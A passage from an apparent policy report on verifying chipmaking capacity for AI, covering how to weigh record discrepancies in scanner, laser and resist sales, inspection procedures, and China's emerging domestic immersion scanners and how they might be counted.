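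The example uses laser chambers instead of missed service visits because a dismantled scanner would also miss visits but would not need new chambers.

The verifier can multiply the factors only if the records are independent. ASML sells the scanners and, through Cymer, many of the lasers. If a clerk mistakenly assigned three South Korean machines, and the parts for them, to a customer in China, that one mistake would explain both discrepancies. The verifier should then count them once, which lowers the odds to about 11 to 19, or a probability of 37 percent. Tokyo Electron's track sales would be a better check on ASML's scanner sales than a second set of ASML's records.

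Separate companies can also share a source of error. If a scanner, its track and its resist all pass through the same trading company, the three suppliers may have the same false address on record. A verifier should ask where each supplier got its information before combining their records.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the chance of a hidden line were put at 1 percent at the outset, the same three independent discrepancies would raise it to only 36 percent. Two governments could accept every record and still disagree about whether to act, because one trusted the accused state more to begin with.

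### Innocent explanations and how to test them

A real discrepancy can have an innocent cause. In 2005, safeguards staff at Thorp, a British plant that reprocessed nuclear fuel, noticed that the accounts showed less plutonium than expected. Lyman recounts that a pipe had been leaking for months, and that about 190 kilograms of plutonium had escaped from it but was still inside the building.

Each common explanation for a chip discrepancy should leave evidence that a hidden line would not.

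| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Crated scanners or unopened resist; purchases just before new export controls | Parts orders for machines supposedly in storage; resist long past its shelf life |
| Scrap or dismantling | The main lens, with the right serial number; dated disposal records | Continued purchases of parts that wear only in use |
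| Poor records | Errors in both directions, with surpluses as well as shortages | Shortages only, concentrated in the tools for one kind of line |
| A research line | Small, irregular orders of many different resists | Large, steady orders of a few resists |

Research lines need particular care because a scanner bought for research could also be used for production. On the earlier estimate, one immersion scanner in steady use can support 3,000 wafers a month, more than half the capacity of the reference line. A research institute that owns one should probably declare it, whatever the institute is studying.

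After finding a discrepancy, the verifier should first ask the state privately about a specific item, such as the location of a particular scanner. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA has to let a state clarify an inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it cannot draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to respond. The verifier should then compare the answer with records that the state does not control, because Iraq's "recreated" documents showed that a state's own paperwork may be weak evidence.

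If the records still do not agree, inspectors need to visit. The protocol normally requires at least 24 hours' written notice, with reasons, and lets a state arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets. A fab could cover its wafers and screens while inspectors read serial numbers. Longer delays are dangerous because they give a state time to move equipment. In June 1991, Iraq kept inspectors out of a military camp for three days and removed the enrichment equipment before they got in. The inspectors later photographed the equipment on a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles. A scanner takes much longer to pack, so a day's notice should be acceptable.

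Suppose the owner then says that all three missing scanners were dismantled and shows inspectors three main lenses with the right serial numbers. Assume inspectors would have an 80 percent chance of seeing these lenses if the story is true, and a 5 percent chance if the scanners are running in a hidden line. The odds of a hidden line then fall by a factor of 16, from 56:19 to about 3.5:19, which is a probability of 16 percent. That is still higher than the original probability of 5 percent, and the surplus laser chambers remain unexplained.

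An agreement would need deadlines for resolving discrepancies. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel plant where about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment, but the operator resisted opening the equipment to prove this. It did so only after the discrepancy became public, then spent more than two years and $100 million bringing the figure below 10 kilograms. If a chip verifier let a discrepancy go unresolved for that long, a hidden line would have plenty of time to operate.

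### Deterrence and false alarms

Safeguards do not have to catch every violation to be useful. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the official aim of IAEA safeguards, which includes deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". If the combined records gave a 20 percent chance each year of finding a hidden line, the chance of finding it within five years would be 67 percent. A state that wanted a secret source of chips for a decade would have to expect discovery, and it could not be sure which suppliers were sharing their records.

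That calculation assumes that each year brings a new and independent chance of detection. If a systematic error hides the line in the first year, it will probably hide it in the second. Baker argues that a weak verification system will also probably look weak to the states it covers, and so deter them less. Two inspections a year at Tuwaitha did not stop Iraq from building a secret programme.

Making the system more sensitive would produce more false alarms. If a verifier kept separate accounts for 40 fabs and accepted a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each one every year, it should expect two false alarms a year even if nobody cheated. Lyman thinks that nuclear inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as people tolerate strict security at airports. But a passenger who sets off a metal detector loses only a few minutes, while a government that is falsely accused may stop cooperating,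 or suspect that its rivals want an excuse to look inside its fabs.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the verifier does next. A private question about 400 litres of resist takes a fab a few hours of work to answer, so a verifier can ask many such questions. It should require much stronger evidence before a visit, preferably from suppliers that do not share records, and stronger evidence still before a public accusation. With these standards in place, a 5 percent false alarm rate seems tolerable for resist accounts.

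Deterrence would work best against a state that needs to keep its production line secret for many years. At the same 20 percent annual chance of discovery, a state in a hurry would face only a 36 percent chance over two years. In that time, the reference line could make about three million AI processors at the middle yield estimated earlier.

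## Chinese-made tools and materials

Most of the records described so far belong to companies outside China, so they don't cover what China makes for itself. A tool ledger has a separate entry for domestic production. Until recently, a verifier could have entered zero for immersion scanners, but Chinese companies now build a small number of them and sell large numbers of some other chipmaking tools. Even complete Dutch, Japanese and American records would therefore miss a little more of China's capacity each year.

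### How far each tool has come

| Tool or material | Chinese makers' share | Most advanced known use |
|---|---|---|
| Etch and deposition tools | Over 40% of Chinese purchases in 2025 | Production at SMIC; use at 7 nm is likely but undocumented |
| Dry scanners | 18% of Chinese lithography purchases in 2025, on an unclear basis | Production lines for logic and memory, according to the maker |
| Immersion scanners | Close to zero | Tests at SMIC and Huawei on simpler chips |
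| Coater tracks | Small; Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the world market | 28 nm-class tracks |
| Light sources | Small; three foreign makers have over 80% of the world market | Older dry scanners |
| Immersion resist | Under 1% | Products for 28 nm, with little volume |

The purchase shares come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, which also cites the Chinese industry association's figure of 35 percent for all equipment in 2025. CFi.CN's *国产DUV光刻机量产突破 28nm设备加速替代* (2026) gives 13.6 percent of a $49.3 billion market, or $6.7 billion, but it also reports revenue of $5.1 billion for one Chinese company, Naura. The cleaning specialist ACM Research earned another $900 million, which leaves about $700 million for every other Chinese toolmaker. The 13.6 percent figure therefore looks too low, unless much of Naura's revenue comes from other products.

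Chinese etch and deposition tools have advanced the most, partly because chipmakers accepted worse results. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC and the memory maker CXMT kept using domestic tools despite losing significant yield. Chipmakers also give local toolmakers the settings and data from their best foreign machines. 快科技's *直指先进封装！中微首台等离子切割机交付* (2026) reports that AMEC, an etch specialist, had more than 9,300 processing chambers on some 220 production lines in China and abroad by September 2026. On the earlier assumptions, the reference line's 19 etch tools would have 76 chambers, or 0.8 percent of AMEC's total.

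According to Tom's Hardware, fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese makers since the end of 2025. A fab that only just met that rule would leave about half of its new tools out of foreign records. The owner of a hidden production line could go further and buy every etch tool from Chinese makers.

The main Chinese maker of dry scanners is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE). Sputnik's *中国新一代光刻机模型亮相第九届中国进博会* (2026) reports the company's claim in November that its current models had processed more than ten million wafers on Chinese production lines and were available over 92 percent of the time. The 18 percent share for lithography is doubtful if it refers to money. China spent about €8.1 billion on ASML's machines in 2025, so an 18 percent domestic share would be worth about €1.8 billion, enough for more than a hundred scanners at the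 $16 million that SMEE charged for one in December. The figure probably counts machines, many of them simple ones for packaging. Still, a hidden line needs only a couple of dry scanners, which could be Chinese-made.

China depends much more on foreign companies for tracks, lasers and resist. According to Tom's Hardware, tracks from Kingsemi, a company in Shenyang, are in the 28 nm class, and the next target is 14 nm. Beijing RSLaser's prototype laser, designed for 90 and 65 nm scanners, fires 4,000 pulses a second, while immersion scanners use about 6,000. Nata's resist passed a customer's tests in 2020 but has sold little since. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, another resist maker, thinks China is five years from mass-producing its core advanced resists.

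These remaining imports would give a verifier indirect evidence of domestic scanners. If a Chinese scanner uses a Tokyo Electron track, that company's records will contain a track with no matching ASML or Nikon machine. The scanner will also need imported resist, though in small quantities. Both clues will become less useful as Chinese tracks and resists improve.

### The first domestic immersion scanners

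SMEE has tried to build advanced scanners since 2002, with little commercial success. It built a prototype 90 nm dry scanner in 2011, and Tom's Hardware has published conflicting accounts of whether that machine sold in quantity. In late 2023 a shareholder announced that SMEE had developed a 28 nm immersion machine, then withdrew the statement.

Yuliangsheng, a younger company founded in 2022 and affiliated with the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, seems to have moved faster. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC had begun testing its immersion scanner. The machine could make 28 nm chips and might reach 7 nm with multipatterning, according to *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool* (van Gerven, 2025). Most of its parts were Chinese, and the newspaper compared it to an ASML model from 2008.

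On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders, 7 billion yuan in capital and no website. One anonymous source said the company had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and that its machine was far from matching ASML's. Corporate and recruitment records show that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address.

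In September the Financial Times reported that Huawei was coordinating the whole effort, investing in the companies that make scanners and their parts and helping get the machines into fabs. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* quotes a Bernstein analyst, Lin Qingyuan, who calls this "a project management role". The newspaper's sources also gave a higher production figure of 12 machines from Yuliangsheng by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

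It is unclear how the two figures relate. The 12 may include Aishengna's five, or prototypes that will never leave the laboratory. If the two companies are producing scanners separately, the total would be 17. The difference matters to a verifier because seven extra scanners could be enough for a hidden line, even if each were much slower than ASML's.

### The lenses from Zeiss

Two of the newspaper's sources said Yuliangsheng's machines use projection lenses made by Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, but industry insiders said such lenses could be bought second-hand in China. Huawei is trying to end this dependence. A fund it backs paid about $15 million in 2023 for 37 percent of Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, an optics maker spun out of a company whose customers include ASML.

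If the report is right, some of the first domestic scanners add little to China's total. A Zeiss lens in a Yuliangsheng machine probably came out of an ASML machine, which can no longer print without it, so China has replaced one scanner with another that is probably worse. Lenses bought abroad or held as spares would be exceptions.

The same substitution could mislead inspectors. A state could claim to have dismantled a missing ASML scanner and show the lens as proof, then use that lens in a domestic scanner on a hidden line for the rest of the year. Seeing the lens once would therefore not be enough, and inspectors would need to seal it or watch someone destroy it.

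### Deliveries and results since July

The reports disagree about whether the first machines have reached customers. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) said on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered five. Reuters had said only that deliveries were due later in the year, and in November CFi.CN still described them as expected. The DIGITIMES report may be premature or may count prototypes.

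By early December, no public report had given a measured speed, overlay or yield for any of these scanners. TrendForce reports that SMIC has bought some of Yuliangsheng's machines but still relies on ASML's for production. At a trade fair in Shanghai in November, SMEE displayed models of its dry scanners but no immersion machine.

Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying in October that Chinese lithography makers have made no significant progress and lack motivation. He has an obvious interest in reassuring shareholders, and the claim about motivation is also hard to reconcile with the money that the Chinese state and Huawei are spending.

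There is also good reason to doubt Chinese announcements. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that local governments and companies exaggerate their progress to win recognition and funding from Beijing. Its example is an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou that local media celebrated as a way to do without ASML, although it draws patterns far too slowly for mass production. Boasting is a less likely explanation for the news about the immersion scanner, because it came from anonymous sources and Aishengna and Yuliangsheng have announced nothing. However, this also leaves outsiders with very little to check.

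China's EUV programme is further from producing chips. Tom's Hardware, drawing on a Reuters investigation, describes a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory that has generated EUV light since early 2025 but has not exposed a wafer. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* names precise optics as a major obstacle. A working domestic EUV scanner would be a serious problem for a verifier because it would not appear in foreign sales records and would need fewer exposures per wafer than an immersion scanner. For the next few years, immersion scanners are the more pressing concern.

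### How large a gap 25 scanners could leave

If Aishengna keeps to its plan, it will have made 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027. ASML sells that many in about ten weeks. On the earlier estimate, one ASML machine supports 3,000 wafer starts a month at 7 nm. Suppose a domestic scanner does half as much work and can print 7 nm chips:

25 × 3,000 × 0.5 = 37,500 wafer starts a month

That is more than seven times the capacity of the reference line, and none of it would appear in ASML's or Nikon's sales records. The five machines planned for 2026 could support one and a half reference lines on their own.

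| Work done compared with an ASML scanner | Wafer starts a month from 25 scanners | Reference lines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37,500 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 18,750 | 3.75 |
| 10% | 7,500 | 1.5 |
| Any, but unable to print 7 nm | 0 | 0 |

Both conditions are very uncertain. The 50 percent figure is an assumption without test data, and a new scanner that breaks down often could easily fall short of it. The ability to print 7 nm chips is the more doubtful condition. UBS, according to TNW, thinks Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004, while the Financial Times compares it to ASML in 2008. ASML did not ship the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di until 2015.

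Poor yield would reduce the number of chips, but the line might still be useful. South Korean experts guess that initial yields will be 10 to 20 percent and that testing will take two to three years, according to ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026). At 10 percent, 37,500 wafers a month would still give about 3.2 million Ascend 950 processors a year, twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026. However, yields for such large dies could be much lower than the experts' guess, and a company that has to make a profit could not keep operating at 10 percent.

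A domestic scanner could help a hidden line even if it cannot print the finest layers. One ASML scanner can make about 60 percent of the immersion exposures the reference line needs. If that machine printed all the difficult layers, two domestic scanners, each half as fast, could print the rest. The verifier would then be looking for one missing ASML scanner instead of two.

Domestic scanners could also take over work on 28 nm chips in declared fabs. If they ran at half the speed of ASML machines, 25 of them would free about 12 ASML machines for 7 nm production. Moving those machines to a hidden site would leave them missing from the tool ledger, but using them in their current fabs would only add to the country's latent capacity.

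### What the forecasts measure

In June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna, the AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese immersion scanners able to make 7 nm chips would enter large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038. The news does not contradict the forecast, because it concerns a small batch of 28 nm-class machines going to fabs for testing, a much earlier stage.

The forecast uses two methods, both based on ASML's history. The first starts from the 27 to 30 years that the global industry took to get from early deep ultraviolet machines to 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and adding 27 years to its first krypton fluoride scanner in 2011 gives 2038. The second method treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's 2007 scanners, which were eight to 11 years away from 7 nm. Adding those years to 2025 gives 2033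 to 2036.

| Milestone | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of 28 nm-class immersion scanners | 2026 | Anonymous sources, July 2026 |
| Trial 7 nm line using only Chinese tools | By about 2030 | Target proposed by Chinese academics and executives |
| 7 nm-capable immersion scanners in large-scale commercial use | 2032–2038 | AI Futures Project |
| EUV scanners in large-scale commercial use | 2037–2044 | AI Futures Project |

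The AI Futures Project acknowledges that ASML's history alone is a weak basis for a forecast. ASML had to find out which approaches worked, while Chinese engineers can study its machines, hire its former staff and use AI to write software. But ASML had better suppliers and the world's best chipmakers as partners. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March that China would have fully domestic deep ultraviolet tools by 2030.

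Verifiers should also worry about domestic scanners before they reach large-scale commercial use. A commercial fab will buy them in quantity only if they come close to ASML's in speed and yield, or if the government makes it buy them. A hidden line needs only a handful of machines that can print some usable 7 nm wafers, at almost any cost, and such machines could exist several years before 2032. The trial line in the table, which leading figures at Naura and YMTC helped propose, would have such machines if it worked, and it would not appear in foreign tool records.

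### Following the imported parts

As long as Chinese scanner makers need foreign parts, a verifier could use those parts to estimate how many scanners China makes. A scanner has tens of thousands of parts, but the verifier would want to track only a few. The best ones to track, such as the projection lens and the laser, are hard to make, come from one or two suppliers, carry a serial number, and go into each machine in a known quantity.

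ASML and Zeiss could list the lenses in scanners that have left service and ask the last owners where they are. Cymer and Gigaphoton could report any complete laser or replacement chamber that goes to a buyer other than a known scanner maker. A Chinese-made scanner with a foreign laser would keep needing new chambers, so the verifier would have a recurring sign of use as well as the one-time sale of the laser.

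The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and the United States could start this without China's consent, although they would need it to read the serial number of a lens inside a Chinese fab. Japan may have the most to contribute. One Tom's Hardware article reports that many critical components come from Japan and that delays have limited production to about five machines this year. Another says nobody knows what Japanese equipment the scanners contain. The Japanese government could probably find out by asking its own companies.

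Second-hand sales through intermediaries are the method's immediate weakness. In the longer term the method will stop working, because Huawei is paying Chinese companies to make replacements for these parts. Once one of them makes an adequate lens, lens records will no longer help detect new domestic scanners.

Lin, the Bernstein analyst, argues that further export controls could push fabs to work with Chinese scanner makers and speed up those makers' progress. A ban on selling and servicing ASML's machines could therefore shift future capacity towards tools that foreign records do not cover. Allowing sales but recording them would give fabs less reason to look for Chinese substitutes.

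### Inspecting the toolmakers

A more durable remedy would be to make states declare the factories that build scanners as well as the fabs that use them. Under the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements, states already declare where they make key parts of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, as well as where they run the centrifuges.

Each scanner maker would report the serial number, buyer and destination of every finished machine. Inspectors could check the reports by counting machines as they left the factory, without seeing the optics or software, which the maker would want to protect. At 20 a year, one machine would leave about every two and a half weeks, in several large crates. Inspectors would also need to know how many machines the maker kept for its own research, since a prototype can print wafers too.

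Visits to toolmakers could also turn up missing ASML scanners that someone had taken apart to copy. Industry executives told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies often buy foreign equipment for this purpose and never use it for production.

This remedy needs China's full consent, and it shifts the completeness problem from fabs to scanner factories, since a state able to hide a fab might also hide a scanner factory. Hiding one would be difficult at present because few Chinese companies can make the critical parts and all of them have tried to work with the same handful of scanner makers. It would get easier as the industry grew.

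Inspecting every maker of etch and deposition tools would be a much bigger job, because China has several large ones that ship hundreds of tools a year. A realistic agreement would probably cover immersion and EUV scanners, and perhaps their lasers and lenses.

### Counting before output grows

A verifier needs a reliable starting count, whatever method it uses to track new machines. China may have somewhere between five and 20 domestic immersion scanners at the end of 2026, including prototypes. If it then made 20 a year, it would have about 80 more by the end of 2030. If those 80 were capable of 7 nm production and each had half the output of an ASML scanner, they could support 120,000 wafer starts a month. Inspectors taking an inventory in 2026 or 2027 would have to account for a small number of machines at a few known companies. If they waited until 2030, they would have to reconstruct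 four years of production from the makers' own books.

Serial numbers would help a little with a late count. If a maker numbers its scanners from 1 upwards, and inspectors see a random sample, they can estimate how many exist:

estimated total = highest number seen × (1 + 1 ÷ machines seen) − 1

If inspectors saw ten scanners and the highest serial number was 44, they would estimate that about 47 had been built. Statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. If a maker expected inspections, it could defeat the method by skipping numbers or using a separate series for a hidden line, so the method works best on machines built before anyone agreed to a count.

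The baseline should include finished scanners in the makers' stock, spare lenses and lasers, and machines under test, so that a state could not hold back a reserve. Supplier states could compile an inventory of foreign-made equipment now from their own companies' records, but the inventory of Chinese-made equipment would depend on China's declaration and on visits to check it.

### What China might want in return

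China has a strong reason to refuse both the inventory and the factory visits. A list of its scanner makers, their output and their foreign suppliers would help the United States decide whom to sanction next. Several of the companies involved are already under US restrictions, and the imported parts are an obvious target for further restrictions. China would presumably insist that an international body hold the data and that no member use it for export controls, but it might still doubt that the United States would keep such a promise.

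China would probably also want the same rules for everyone. ASML would have to let inspectors count the machines leaving its factory in Veldhoven, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel would have to declare their scanners. Allowing the count should be easier for ASML than for Aishengna, since ASML already publishes how many machines it sells.

The most valuable concession would be a guarantee that Chinese fabs could keep buying and servicing older ASML scanners for declared lines. The AI Futures Project considers ASML's machines by far the better economic choice for any Chinese fab that can get them, so a reliable supply should slow the switch to domestic machines. More of China's capacity would then stay in records that outsiders can check. The United States would have to ease its pressure on Chinese chipmaking, and the MATCH Act would do the opposite.
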